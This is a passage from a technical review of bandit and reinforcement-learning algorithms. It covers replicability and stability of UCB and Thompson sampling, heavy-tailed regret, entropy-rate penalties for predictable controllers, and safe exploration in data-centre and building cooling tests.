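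Replicability also makes it possible to use ordinary statistical tests. The standard test for whether one page beats another assumes that the number of visitors who saw each page was fixed beforehand. Under UCB that number depends on the clicks, so the test can mislead. With a replicable algorithm the numbers are the same on almost every run. An analyst who wants at most a 5 percent chance of a false finding can set ρ to 0.025 and raise the test's threshold from 1.96 standard errors to 2.25. But halving ρ from 0.05 to 0.025 takes about four times as much data. Replicability is also more than the test requires, since only how often each action is used has to be predictable, not the order, and stable algorithms meet that weaker requirement.

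## Theorems on how much behaviour and losses vary between runs

An operator sees only one run of a learning system. Slightly different luck might have changed how often the system showed each page or how much reward it lost. Replicable algorithms remove nearly all of this variation, but their regret is much higher. Ordinary algorithms don't remove it, though some vary far less than others.

### Two equally good pages

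Suppose a site doesn't know that its pages A and B each get clicks from half of their visitors. The site loses nothing by showing either page, but its algorithm still has to choose how to divide the traffic.

Kalvit and Zeevi (2021), in *A Closer Look at the Worst-case Behavior of Multi-armed Bandit Algorithms*, proved that under UCB each page's share settles at one half. If the pages differ by a gap Δ, the result depends on how Δ compares with √(ln T/T), which is about 0.37 percentage points for a million visitors. When Δ is much larger than that, the better page's share tends to 1. When it is much smaller, the share tends to 1/2. In between, if Δ = √(θ·ln T/T) for some fixed θ, the share settles at the λ that solves

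1/√(1 − λ) − 1/√λ = √(θ/ρ)

Here ρ is the multiplier in UCB's margin, √(ρ·ln t/n), and the standard version has ρ = 2. Each visit lowers the score of the page shown, so UCB keeps the two pages' scores close together. If the averages equal the true rates, setting the two scores equal gives this equation. For a million visitors, it predicts the following.

| Gap in click rates (percentage points) | Better page's share | Clicks lost |
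|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 0.1 | 57% | 430 |
| 0.7 | 83% | 1,190 |
| 1 | 89% | 1,140 |
| 10 | 99.75% | 250 |

The shares change with the gap, but for any given gap the limit is a fixed number, the same on every run.

Thompson sampling behaves differently in one of the two extreme cases that Kalvit and Zeevi solved exactly. If nobody ever clicks on either page, each page's share of visitors again tends to one half. If every visitor clicks on whichever page they see, the number who see page A is equally likely to be anything from zero to the full total, however long the run. One run in five then gives one of the two identical pages at least 90 percent of the traffic, and the number of visitors who see page A differs between two runs by an average of a third of all visitors.

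In the second case, if page A has had n₁ visitors and page B n₂, and all of them clicked, Thompson sampling shows A next with probability (n₁ + 1)/(n₁ + n₂ + 2). The first visitor is equally likely to get either page. If she gets A, the second visitor gets A with probability 2/3, and if he does too, the third gets it with probability 3/4. An early lead therefore tends to last. If nobody clicks, the probability is (n₂ + 1)/(n₁ + n₂ + 2) instead, which favours the page with fewer visitors and evens out the split.

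When everybody clicks, the distribution for a page with little data spreads downwards from 1, so its sampled value is usually lower than that of a page with more data. When nobody clicks, the distribution spreads upwards from 0 and the sampled value is usually higher. Under UCB, uncertainty always raises a page's score.

For click rates between these extremes, Kalvit and Zeevi had only simulations, in which they ran each algorithm 20,000 times for 10,000 rounds. Under UCB, page A's share formed a bell curve around one half. Under Thompson sampling, the distribution seemed to flatten quickly as the click rate rose from zero, until A's share could be close to 0 or close to 1. A common variant of Thompson sampling that uses normal distributions also produced shares that varied widely. According to *Sampling Allocation of LinUCB* (Liu, Tan and Xu, 2026), Han (2026) has since confirmed that some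 actions' shares under Thompson sampling can have random limits.

Thompson sampling's counts also become predictable if one page is clearly better. The split is random only when the pages are tied or nearly tied, with a gap of up to about 1/√T, or 0.1 percentage points for a million visitors. Such gaps are common in practice, because companies often test versions of a product that hardly differ. The random split doesn't lose the operator any clicks, but it can matter to others. Kalvit and Zeevi give the example of a platform that divides tasks among workers. Two equally good workers would expect similar amounts of work, but Thompson sampling may give nearly all of it to one of them.

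But UCB's shares settle very slowly. By a rough calculation, with two pages at a click rate of 0.5, the standard deviation of page A's share is about 8 percentage points after 10,000 visitors, 7 after a million and 5 after a trillion. So after a million visitors, about one run in seven is still split 60 to 40 or more unevenly. Kalvit and Zeevi think this slowness explains why earlier researchers concluded from simulations that UCB's shares never settle.

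### Stable algorithms and ordinary confidence intervals

The usual 95 percent confidence interval for a page's click rate is its average plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. This interval and the standard test for comparing two pages can both be unreliable when the number of visits depends on the clicks.

Suppose a page's true click rate is 0.5, and the site compares it with an alternative that it knows also gets 0.5. The site checks the page after 100 visits and again after 10,000, and drops it if the average is more than 1.96 standard errors below 0.5 at either check. Otherwise the page continues to a million visits. An ordinary 95 percent interval calculated from whatever data the page ends up with will miss the true rate nearly 10 percent of the time instead of 5, because each check can stop data collection when the average happens to be low.

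In 1982, Lai and Wei found a condition that makes the ordinary interval valid in spite of this dependence. Let n_T(a) be the number of times the algorithm has taken action a by round T. The algorithm is stable if, for every action, there are non-random numbers n*_T(a) such that

n_T(a)/n*_T(a) → 1 in probability, and n*_T(a) → ∞, as T → ∞

For UCB with two equal pages, n*_T(a) is T/2. In the example with two checks, no such number exists, because a page may end with 100 visits or a million.

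Praharaj and Khamaru (2025), in *On Instability of Minimax Optimal Optimism-Based Bandit Algorithms*, explain why the condition works by splitting the error in an action's average into two factors. Writing n for the action's count, n* for its fixed value and μ for its true mean,

√n·(average − μ) = √(n*/n) × (sum of the n errors)/√n*

Each error is the difference between one reward and μ. The next error has an expected value of zero given everything that came before, whatever rule chose the action. A central limit theorem for such sums makes the last factor approximately normal if its accumulated variance settles at a fixed value. That variance is n/n* times the variance of a single reward, so stability is the condition the theorem requires. Stability also makes √(n*/n) tend to 1, so the standardised error follows the usual bell curve. If n/n* stays random, so does the variance, and the errors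 can follow a mixture of narrow and wide curves.

Kalvit and Zeevi simulated the effect on a test of whether two pages differ in mean reward. Page A always gave a reward of 0.5, and page B gave 1 or 0 with equal probability, so the means were equal. Over 20,000 runs of 10,000 rounds, the test statistic was close to normally distributed under UCB but far from it under Thompson sampling. An analyst who applied the standard threshold to the Thompson sampling data could report a false difference, and collecting more data might not help.

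Stability makes a confidence interval valid, but the interval can still be wide. If page A has a click rate of 0.5 and page B has 0.6, UCB shows A only about 2,500 times in a million, so A's rate is known to within about 2 percentage points and B's to within 0.1 percentage points.

An analyst can also use intervals that remain valid under any rule for choosing actions, but these are much wider. *Avoiding the Price of Adaptivity* (Praharaj and Khamaru, 2025) compares the two kinds for contextual problems in which d numbers describe each action and situation. After T rounds, the intervals that are valid under any rule are wider by a factor of about √(d·ln T). When d is at least 2, no method can avoid this extra width in the worst case unless the algorithm is restricted. With two numbers and a million rounds, the factor is about 5, ignoring constants, so an analyst would need nearly 30 times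 as much data for the same precision. The paper gives a stable algorithm that avoids the extra width and has worst-case regret that is optimal up to logarithmic factors.

LinUCB, the version of UCB that companies use for such problems, also allows ordinary inference when the actions are nearly equal. Liu and colleagues proved that when the gaps are no larger than about 1/√T, LinUCB divides its choices as a statistician would to estimate all d weights as precisely as possible (a "D-optimal design"). The margins for uncertainty then decide nearly every choice, so LinUCB keeps picking the action whose reward is most uncertain. Sometimes several divisions are equally informative, and the theorem doesn't determine which of them a run will approach. Larger gaps can make estimation harder. In one setting that Liu and colleagues cite, where the gaps stay fixed, the error in estimating some combinations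 of the weights may shrink only at a rate of T^(−1/4) instead of T^(−1/2), because the system concentrates on the best action.

### The regret that stability adds

UCB is stable, but its worst-case regret is of order √(K·T·ln T), and the best possible order is √(K·T). Algorithms that reach the best order have existed since 2009, when Audibert and Bubeck published MOSS. It replaces UCB's margin with

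√(max{0, ln(T/(K·n))}/n)

This margin is similar to UCB's for a page with few visits, but it shrinks faster as the count grows and reaches zero once the page has had an equal share of the run's visits.

Praharaj and Khamaru proved that MOSS and eight related algorithms are unstable when all actions are equally good. Suppose a million visitors are divided between two equally good pages. After 125,000 visits to each page, luck typically moves a page's average by 0.14 percentage points. UCB's margin is still 1.5 points, so a small difference in the averages shifts the split only slightly. MOSS's margin is 0.33 points, so an ordinary run of bad luck can put one page's score below the other's for the rest of the run. They proved that the probability of one page getting every visitor after the first quarter of the run doesn't shrink to zero as the run gets longer. In simulations with 5,000 runs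 of 10,000 rounds, ordinary confidence intervals missed the true mean substantially too often for all nine algorithms.

Praharaj and Khamaru left open whether a better design could combine stability with the best worst-case regret. Halder, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) show in *Stabilizing Bandits using Regularization* that no algorithm whose regret is at most a constant times √T can be stable, even if it chooses actions at random. Their abstract claims this for Lai and Wei's condition, but the lemma uses a somewhat stronger one, in which the average relative deviation from the fixed values must vanish. The lemma as stated therefore does not rule out an algorithm that meets only the weaker condition.

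An informal argument suggests the conflict. To split its traffic evenly between equal pages on nearly every run, a rule must barely react to differences of about 1/√T, the size that chance produces. It will then also react weakly to slightly larger real differences. If it barely reacts to a gap of k/√T, it loses on the order of k·√T clicks, and k must grow without limit as T grows for the shares to settle. For example, UCB's largest loss in the table above comes at a gap of 0.7 points, and Kalvit and Zeevi's calculation puts that loss at about 0.32·√(T·ln T).

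Halder and colleagues modified Exp3, a randomised rule that limits regret even when an adversary sets the rewards, to make it stable. When two pages tie, every split of probability between them gives the same expected reward. Their version adds a small penalty that grows as any page's probability approaches zero, which makes the even split the unique best choice. It also keeps every probability above a minimum. They prove that these two changes multiply the regret bound by at most a power of ln T.

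That power can cause sizeable losses on runs of realistic length. With Halder and colleagues' example settings, each page must get at least (ln T)²/√T of the traffic, which is 19 percent for a million visitors. If 50 percent of visitors click on one page and 60 percent on the other, the worse page's minimum share alone loses 19,000 clicks. Halder and colleagues' intervals perform well in simulations of 100,000 rounds, but the minimum probability they report for those runs works out to more than 1, so they must have used other settings.

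When nobody tampers with the rewards, UCB achieves stability with less regret than the modified Exp3. Its regret bound exceeds the best order only by a factor of √(ln T), which is 3.7 for a million visitors. A margin that grows slightly faster than √(2·ln ln T)/√n would be enough for stability, though Kalvit and Zeevi warn that narrower margins make average regret worse when one action is clearly best. If somebody tampers with the rewards, changes that total little more than ln T can make UCB favour a bad action indefinitely, while the modified Exp3 can keep its intervals valid as long as the total grows more slowly than √T. To do this, it needs a higher minimum probability, which adds to the regret.

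### Rare runs with very large losses

The theorem about UCB's shares shows only that the counts settle with probability close to 1, so it doesn't rule out an occasional very large loss. A large enough loss matters even if its probability is tiny.

Fan and Glynn (2023), in *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms*, studied algorithms whose average regret reaches Lai and Robbins's lower bound, such as KL-UCB and Thompson sampling. They proved that for many kinds of reward, the probability of losing more than x is roughly

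Pr[R(T) > x] ≈ 1/x

for all x from a small power of T up to a fixed fraction of T. "Roughly" means that the logarithms of the two sides agree in the limit, so the formula leaves out constants and slowly changing factors. Under such a distribution, a loss a thousand times as large is only about a thousand times as rare. Statisticians call this a heavy tail. No algorithm with logarithmic average regret could have a much heavier one, because losses of order T with a probability much above ln T/T would by themselves push the average higher.

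A typical run does not show this. With normally distributed rewards of variance 1 and a gap of 1 between two actions, most runs of a million rounds have a regret of about 28, give or take 10 or so. But the average squared regret grows at least about as fast as T, so the standard deviation over all runs is of order √T, or 1,000 ignoring constants. Nearly all of that standard deviation comes from very rare runs.

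Such runs begin with bad luck for the best action. Suppose a site uses KL-UCB to choose between the two pages with click rates of 0.5 and 0.6, and the first k visitors who see page B, the better page, all fail to click. At visitor t, KL-UCB gives B a score of 1 − t^(−1/k). Page A's score is close to 0.5 by then, so the site tries B again only when t reaches about 2^k. That is about visitor 1,000 after ten misses and about visitor 1,000,000 after twenty. The probability of ten misses in a row is 0.4¹⁰, or one in 9,500, and the site has lost about 100 clicks by the time it tries B again. Twenty misses in a row have a probability of one in 90 million, and the site loses nearly 100,000 clicks before it returns to B.

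Overrating page A, the opposite mistake, can't do comparable damage. The site would keep overrating A for most of the run only if hundreds of thousands of visitors to A clicked unusually often, and the probability of that falls exponentially with the number of visits. An underrated page gets few visits, so about ln T unlucky visits are enough to keep it underrated. Fan and Glynn confirmed that in runs with very large regret, the worse actions' averages are close to their true values.

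When rewards are clicks, losses have a somewhat lighter tail than 1/x. In the example, a loss a thousand times as large was about 9,000 times as rare, which corresponds to a tail of x^(−1.32). The 1/x tail applies to rewards that vary continuously, such as delivery times or blood pressure readings. If such rewards are normally distributed, a few extremely bad results can make the best action look bad, whatever its true mean. With clicks, the worst possible result is a miss, and each miss still provides some evidence about which of the two rates is the true one. When the pages have similar click rates, the tail is close to 1/x again, with an exponent of −1.03 for rates of 0.50 and 0.51.

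Wrong assumptions about the rewards make the tail even heavier. If an algorithm assumes normal rewards with a known variance, and the best action's true variance is twice as large, the probability of being stuck on a worse action for most of the run falls only as 1/√T. The average regret then grows at least about as fast as √T instead of ln T. A large enough underestimate of the variance can bring this growth arbitrarily close to linear in T. Rewards that depend on earlier rewards have a similar effect, as when one bad day on a website tends to follow another.

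### More exploration and thinner tails

Fan and Glynn propose exploring more than would be best for average regret alone. Multiplying the amount of exploration by 1 + b changes the tail of the regret distribution from about 1/x to x^(−(1+b)) or thinner. Doubling the exploration therefore lowers the probability of a loss of order T, where T is the number of rounds, from about 1/T to 1/T². Over a million rounds, that is a drop from about one in a million to one in a trillion.

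On the website, KL-UCB would then abandon page B for a million visitors only after about 40 misses in a row, which has a probability of one in 8 × 10¹⁵. It would show page A about 1,360 times instead of 680, raising the average loss from 68 clicks to 136. Ordinary UCB explores even more and loses about 250 clicks. A similar estimate puts its probability of abandoning page B for the whole run below one in 10⁴⁰.

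In all these cases the tail still falls only as a power of x. Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu (2023), in *Regret Distribution in Stochastic Bandits*, worked out how much regret an operator must accept on a fixed problem to get a tail that falls exponentially. Their earlier paper had shown that any algorithm with roughly logarithmic regret on every fixed problem must have a heavy tail, while an algorithm whose worst-case regret has the best possible order need not. For the cases in between, the later paper shows that if regret on a fixed problem may grow as T^β, with β between 0 and 1/2, the lowest achievable probability of losing a fixed fraction of T is about e^(−T^β), apart from logarithmic factors in the exponent.

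With β = 1/4 and a million rounds, that is e^(−32), or about one in 80 trillion. With β = 1/2 it is e^(−1000), but the regret on easy problems may then grow as √T, which would raise the typical loss from the order of 14 to the order of 1,000. The site would accept this larger loss on every run to prevent something that hardly ever happens. An operator of many small websites would probably prefer the logarithmic rule and tolerate an occasional bad run, but a hospital that gets only one run might not.

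Giving the system the length of the run, T, in advance makes large losses less likely on any fixed problem. The probability of losing x is about e^(−T^β) if the system is given T and e^(−x^β) if it isn't. With β = 1/2, the probability of losing 10,000 in a million rounds is about e^(−1000) with T and e^(−100) without it. Without T, the system can base its early exploration only on the time that has passed.

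Exploring less can therefore make a system less predictable. The greedy rule is the extreme case. Its next action is easy to predict, but in the earlier example it got stuck on the worse action in two runs out of three. KL-UCB explores just enough to minimise average regret, which makes such failures rare but not negligible. Trying the worse page a few hundred more times makes each visit slightly less predictable but the total much more predictable.

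### Short runs and tests before launch

All these theorems describe the limit as runs get longer. Fan and Glynn report that their formula for the tail matches simulations over fairly short runs, but the formula omits constants, which matter most when T is small.

Bad luck also matters more in short runs. With 100 visitors, seven misses in a row are enough for KL-UCB to stop showing page B for the rest of the run, which happens about once in 600 runs. The site loses only about ten clicks, but ten fewer recoveries among 100 patients would be serious. Short runs are a problem for confidence intervals too. UCB's shares still vary by several percentage points after 10,000 rounds, and the stability theorem doesn't quantify how far an interval's true error rate is from 5 percent at that point. This matters for clinical trials, which are often much shorter and need valid conclusions at the end.

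Simulation before launch can check the intervals but is unlikely to reveal the disastrous runs. An engineer who simulates 20,000 runs of KL-UCB on the two pages will almost certainly see none of the one-in-90-million runs, and the average regret will look excellent. She can test for the cause directly by making the first ten visitors to the better page fail to click and counting how many visitors pass before the algorithm tries that page again. KL-UCB will not try it again until about visitor 1,000. UCB, with the margin for a million visitors, will try it again after about three more visitors.

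## Experiments with controllers in simulation and in data centres

An operator can read a learning system's log and switch the system off, but someone who shares a corridor with a delivery robot can usually only watch where it goes and guess where it will go next. Some researchers train controllers to make that guess easier. Engineers who run cooling plants instead mostly limit what a controller may try, and they have tested this on real equipment.

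### How hard a path is to predict

Suppose a controller follows a fixed policy, and let P(x, y) be the probability that the system moves from state x to state y in one step. Let μ(x) be the share of time that the system spends in state x over a long run. The entropy rate of its path is

h = −Σₓ μ(x)·Σ_y P(x, y)·log₂ P(x, y)

The inner sum measures how uncertain the next state is when the system is in state x, and the outer sum averages this over all states. With base-2 logarithms, the entropy rate is in bits per step. It is 1 if every step is a fair coin toss and 0 if an onlooker who knows the pattern can predict every step.

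For example, a warehouse robot is always in one of two aisles. When it is in aisle A, it stays there for the next minute with probability 0.9 and moves to aisle B with probability 0.1. When it is in B, it is equally likely to stay or move. It therefore spends five sixths of its time in A. The uncertainty about its next move is 0.47 bits in A and 1 bit in B, so the entropy rate is 5/6 × 0.47 + 1/6 × 1 = 0.56 bits per minute. A robot that changes aisles every minute has an entropy rate of zero, as does one that never moves.

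The formula assumes an onlooker who sees the whole state and has watched long enough to learn the probabilities. It also assumes a fixed policy. If a robot updates its policy every night, its actions can have a low entropy rate during each day and still surprise people the next morning.

A low entropy rate also doesn't guarantee that people will find a robot predictable. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) suggests using people's demonstrations of a task, and their corrections while the robot works, to estimate what they expect. It treats even these estimates as proxies, and recommends checking them against how surprised people say they are, how accurately they anticipate the robot's actions, and how often they intervene.

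### Rewarding randomness to encourage exploration

Many training methods make controllers less predictable. Soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used one, gives the controller a bonus on top of its usual reward for randomness in its choices, so that it keeps trying different actions. For a single decision, the best policy under this rule takes each action with probability proportional to e^(value/β), where β is the weight of the bonus. If two actions have values of 1.0 and 0.9 and β is 0.1, the controller takes the worse one 27 percent of the time. At β = 0.01, it does so less than once in 20,000 decisions.

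Other methods reward variety in the states a system visits. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) trains language-model agents with a penalty for repeated observations. In one game, an agent trained with the penalty finished in 8 steps. An agent trained without it failed after 50 steps, 31 of which had no effect. The failing agent was stuck in a loop, so an onlooker could have predicted much of its behaviour.

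An agent can visit many states and still follow a predictable path. A robot that tours fifty rooms in a fixed order spreads its time as evenly as possible, but its entropy rate is zero. SAC's entropy bonus is harder to reconcile with predictability because it rewards randomness in each choice of action.

### Training a controller to be predictable

Jarne Ornia, Delimpaltadakis and colleagues (2023), in *Predictable Reinforcement Learning Dynamics through Entropy Rate Minimization*, penalise unpredictability. Their controllers maximise expected reward minus k·h, where h is the entropy rate. With a larger k, the controllers give up more reward for a lower entropy rate.

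The controller doesn't know the probabilities in the formula, and h changes whenever the policy does. Jarne Ornia and colleagues therefore replace h with the long-run average of a quantity that depends only on the state x and the action u:

s(x, u) = −Σ_y P(x, u, y)·log P(x, u, y)

Here P(x, u, y) is the probability that action u leads from state x to state y. The controller trains a neural network on its own experience to predict the next state, and estimates s from the size of the network's errors. It also learns how much uncertainty each action leads to later, in the same way that it learns about later rewards. It may therefore accept an uncertain step now to reach a more predictable part of its environment.

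They prove that a deterministic policy with the lowest possible average of s also has the lowest possible entropy rate. But if the policy is random, s can miss most of the uncertainty. Suppose the warehouse robot tosses a coin every minute to choose between two aisles and always reaches the one it chose. Its entropy rate is 1 bit, but s is zero. The penalty therefore keeps controllers away from unpredictable surroundings but doesn't directly discourage random choices. Engineers can remove that randomness after training by always using the policy's average action.

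The penalty had its intended effect in two small simulated tasks. In one, a robot can cross a slippery floor, where it sometimes spins in a random direction, or go around it. In the other, it can switch off moving obstacles, which slightly reduces its reward. Controllers trained with the penalty consistently avoided the slippery floor and switched off the obstacles, but those trained with PPO, a standard method, did not.

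On a simulated highway, cars with the penalty slowed down and stopped overtaking. At k = 1, their average speed was 10 percent lower than under PPO, and their drives lasted 21 percent longer, probably because they crashed less. Their total reward rose from 18.9 to 20.9, although they earned less per step. Predictable driving wasn't always cautious, though. At a roundabout, the penalised cars kept up a constant high speed to get through quickly, because most of the uncertainty arose there.

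The penalty reduced reward much more in some of the tests with simulated walking robots. The table gives average reward, then estimated entropy rate. Each average covers 50 attempts by each of ten separately trained controllers, which used their policy's average action.

| Robot | No penalty | k = 0.1 | k = 0.25 | k = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 3,145 / 0.74 | 2,279 / −0.20 | 1,794 / −1.51 | 1,212 / −1.98 |
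| Ant | 3,014 / 0.52 | 2,634 / −0.41 | 1,612 / −4.77 | 1,218 / −6.44 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,192 / 0.82 | 5,342 / 0.11 | 5,687 / −0.37 | 4,463 / −0.97 |

Jarne Ornia and colleagues describe the rewards as near-optimal, depending on k, which is fair for HalfCheetah. It lost 14 percent of its reward under the strongest penalty and nothing under the weaker ones. Walker and Ant, however, lost about 60 percent under the strongest penalty. Results varied so much between attempts that the losses at k = 0.1 could be due to chance, but the losses at k = 0.5 are too large for that.

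Ant's results at k = 0.5 suggest that the robot became predictable by hardly walking. In the standard version of this task, it gets one point per step for staying upright. It stayed up for 986 steps on average, so most of its 1,218 points came from not falling over.

The entropy figures in the table are averages of the logarithm of the network's squared error, so they can be negative. A drop of 1 means the typical squared error fell by a factor of about 2.7. The simulator's physics is deterministic, so the figures mainly reflect how well a network had learned to predict the robot's motion. No person watched the robots or tried to guess their next move.

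### Whether the penalty interferes with learning

A controller that avoids uncertainty might never discover a better way of acting. Jarne Ornia and colleagues say this isn't a problem in theory, because they assume that every policy eventually visits every state. But that assumption doesn't limit how long it takes to reach a state, and a controller that reaches a useful state once in a million steps will learn little about it.

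The practical argument is stronger. Early in training the network predicts badly, so the penalty is mostly noise and doesn't push the controller in any consistent direction. The controllers also train for a while before the penalty begins.

The results don't settle whether the penalty hinders learning. HalfCheetah's reward suggests that a moderate penalty need not do so. Walker may have lost reward because the penalty hindered its learning, or because it learned just as well but settled on a more predictable way of moving that earned less. Removing the penalty late in training and checking whether the reward recovers could help separate these explanations.

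Results from a version built on SAC are also mixed. Raising k from 0.5 to 1 increased average reward from 5,236 to 6,173 for Ant but reduced it from 2,645 to 1,557 for Hopper, a one-legged robot. The comparison didn't include SAC without a penalty, so it doesn't show how much the penalty reduced reward.

*Trajectory Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Predictable and Robust Control* (You, Wang and Liu, 2025) describes a method that keeps SAC's bonus for randomness and adds a reward for actions that a neural network can predict. The paper reports more regular movements, higher rewards and better resistance to disturbances than earlier methods on simulated walking tasks. But the network predicts each action from the previous action, the current state and the next state, which an onlooker doesn't know in advance. The method therefore rewards actions that are easy to reconstruct afterwards, which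 are not always easy to foresee. For example, if a robot steps left or right at random, the network can infer the direction from the robot's new position, so the step would count as predictable.

*Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (2025) plans for an observer trying to guess the agent's next action or state. The method needed a small penalty per step to ensure that the agent reached its goal. Otherwise, the agent could get stuck repeating the action the observer expected, without going anywhere. Ant may have learned similar behaviour.

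In most of these experiments, a controller learns in simulation and the researchers then measure its finished policy. The penalty may make that policy easier to predict, but it doesn't guarantee that the controller will behave predictably while it is learning.

### Growing a set of settings believed safe

A penalty doesn't forbid any particular action, so it is a weak safeguard for equipment that a single bad setting can damage. SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, starts with at least one setting known to be safe and tries others only when the evidence indicates they are safe too.

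Suppose an engineer wants to slow the fans in a server room to save power while keeping the air below 27°C. She knows that lowering the fan speed by one percentage point raises the temperature by at most 0.3°C, and that readings are accurate to within 0.2°C. At 80 percent speed the reading is 24°C, so the true temperature is at most 24.2°C. That leaves a margin of 2.8°C, which is enough to lower the speed by 9 points. At 71 percent the reading is 25.1°C, so the true temperature is at most 25.3°C, and she can lower the speed by another 5 points, to 66 percent. The steps become smaller as the room gets closer to the limit.

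SafeOpt uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an estimate and a margin of error for every setting, including untested ones. In the version that *Efficient safe learning for controller tuning with experimental validation* (2023) describes, a setting counts as safe if the highest plausible value of every restricted quantity is within its limit. According to *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015), which applies the method to small drones, SafeOpt chooses among safe settings that could turn out to be the best or could show that more settings are safe. It tests the one with the most uncertain performance.

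SafeOpt combines exploration and exploitation throughout the run. *Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (2020) instead begins with a fixed number of random tests inside a region known to be safe. The algorithm then uses the results to enlarge that region and chooses actions within it by upper confidence bound (UCB). An operator can announce in advance how long the random phase will last and which region it will stay within.

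These methods can miss the best setting. If fan speeds between 50 and 60 percent would cause overheating because of resonance in the ducts, but 45 percent would be safe, a method that starts above 60 and extends its safe set step by step will never reach 45. The guarantee also depends on the statistical model. If the temperature can rise faster than the engineer assumed, her first step may already be too large.

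*Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2018) explains that SafeOpt's guarantees also apply only when one decision doesn't affect the starting state of the next. A server room stays cool for a while after the fans slow down, so a short test can make a dangerous setting look safe. The engineer has to wait for the temperature to settle after each change.

### Blocking actions with a separate check

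Engineers can also let the controller propose any action and have a separate program check it before it reaches the equipment. *Toward Multiphysics-Informed Machine Learning for Sustainable Data Center Operations* (2025) describes a check based on a thermodynamic model. Such programs typically replace a forbidden action with the closest permitted one. Suppose the temperature limit is 27°C, and the model predicts 27.5°C at the controller's proposed fan speed of 60 percent. If each extra percentage point of fan speed lowers the temperature by 0.1°C, the program sets the fans to 65 percent.

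A program can enforce a limit on a setting exactly, for example by refusing any speed below 50 percent, but a check on the resulting temperature depends on a prediction that will sometimes be wrong. For this reason, *Toward Multiphysics-Informed Machine Learning* claims to reduce violations rather than eliminate them. Another way to catch bad predictions, described in *Machine Learning Guided Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026), is to require the model to respect known physical relationships. For instance, a higher heat load should never reduce the power needed for cooling.

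*Anytime-Competitive Reinforcement Learning with Policy Prior* (2023) warns that the risk of overheating in a data centre is especially high during early exploration, and uses the existing rule-based controller as a guide. A test that counts only the finished policy's violations would miss those that occur during early exploration.

### Three hours of exploration on a server floor

*Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (Lazic, Boutilier and colleagues, 2018) reports a test of a controller on one server floor of a large Google data centre. Dozens of air-handling units cool the floor, each with a fan and a water valve. The existing controllers worked separately, one per unit, and engineers had tuned them by hand.

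The new controller knew almost nothing about the floor at first. For three hours it varied every fan and valve at random, changing each one every 30 seconds by

new setting = old setting + a random amount between −Δ and Δ

A setting could vary only within a range that past operation had shown to be safe, and Δ limited wear on the equipment. Suppose the range for a fan is 40 to 80 percent and Δ is 2 points. An operator knows that in five minutes the speed will be inside the range and within 20 points of its current value, though she can't predict the exact speed.

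The controller used the data to fit a linear model of how each unit affects nearby temperatures and air pressures. It then planned ahead with the model, applied only the first step of the plan, and planned again 30 seconds later. It kept correcting the model when a prediction was far off, but stopped exploring deliberately. Lazic and colleagues note that a controller in long-term use might have to explore again when conditions change.

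To test whether the random exploration was necessary, the researchers trained two other models. One used a week of records from the old controllers, 56 times as much data as the exploration had produced. The other used three hours of greedy control, in which the controller always chose the action with the lowest cost predicted by its current model. They ran the controller with each model for about a day and compared costs over periods when temperature and pressure were close to target. On the controller's cost scale, the model trained on random exploration averaged 110, the one trained on old records 118, and the one trained on greedy control 140.

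Conditions differed between the days, and the cooling water was warmer when the greedy model ran. But the exploring model also had the lowest cost in each of four groups with similar water temperature and server load. The old records varied so little that a model could fit them well without learning what the fans and valves did.

Lazic and colleagues also compared a day of the new controller with a week of the old ones at the same kind of temperature target. The new controller's cost was 17.9 percent lower on its own cost scale, although the old controllers did better when the water was cold and the load was low. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) cites the 17.9 percent as a cost reduction, but the scale only approximates money. In dollars, the new controller cost 6 percent less, or about 9 percent less when it directly controlled the temperature in front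 of the servers. These percentages apply to the cost of cooling the server floor. Each comes from about one day of operation, so Lazic and colleagues call for longer tests to measure the savings precisely.

### Three months in each of two buildings

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes adapting an algorithm developed for Google's data centres to two other sites. One was a university's cooling plant, and the other served a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. DeepMind and Google ran the tests with Trane, which supplies building controls.

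Every five minutes, the controller chose settings such as water temperatures, pump flow and the number of cooling towers in use.

1. It generated up to 100,000 combinations that obeyed 59 limits on the settings, with more of them close to the current settings than far away.
2. Ten neural networks predicted each combination's energy use and its effects on 24 measurements that also had limits.
3. It discarded a combination if a predicted measurement came too close to its limit. The more the networks disagreed, the wider the safety margin.
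4. In 95 percent of cases it took the combination with the lowest predicted energy use, after a penalty for disagreement between the networks. In the other 5 percent it explored, choosing at random but favouring combinations that looked promising and uncertain.

At that rate, it explored about 14 times a day. Staff could know in advance how often it would explore and within what limits, but not when or with which settings. The networks also retrained on the latest data each day, which changed the policy.

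The people responsible for the plants wanted safeguards beyond a list of limits. An operator had to turn a switch before the controller's settings took effect. Control returned automatically to the building's existing rules if the controller broke a limit by too much or found no permitted action. Either side could also stop the controller by hand, but only Trane could restart it. Fixed rules determined how many chillers to run, because a chiller could not switch on and off more than once every two hours. Before using a new model, the engineers tested whether it reproduced dozens of relationships they already knew, for instance that running two chillers at low load wastes energy.

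Writing down the limits was difficult because facility managers had never needed to state them so exactly. Some limits conflicted, which left the controller with no permitted action, and others excluded settings that the building's own rules used. The engineers had to work through these cases with Trane and relax some limits during the tests.

The controller and the existing rules ran the plant on alternate days for three months at each site. Luo and colleagues discarded the first two hours after every handover and compared hours with similar weather and demand. The controller reduced the cooling plant's energy use by 9 percent at the university and 13 percent at the other building. The savings grew over time, but the team had also fixed software problems and the weather had become cooler, so learning may account for only part of the improvement.

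The controller kept learning throughout the tests, so the recorded violations cover both training and use. Luo and colleagues report that at one site it kept the measurements within their limits most of the time, about as often as the existing rules did. Both sometimes broke limits that turned out to be too strict.

As on the server floor, old records were of little use for training the controller. They covered less than a year, and many settings never changed in that time, so the predictions of networks trained on them often did not depend on the settings. Luo and colleagues eventually trained only on the controller's own data, although they had about ten times as much from the old rules. A very predictable controller may therefore produce poor data for training its successor.

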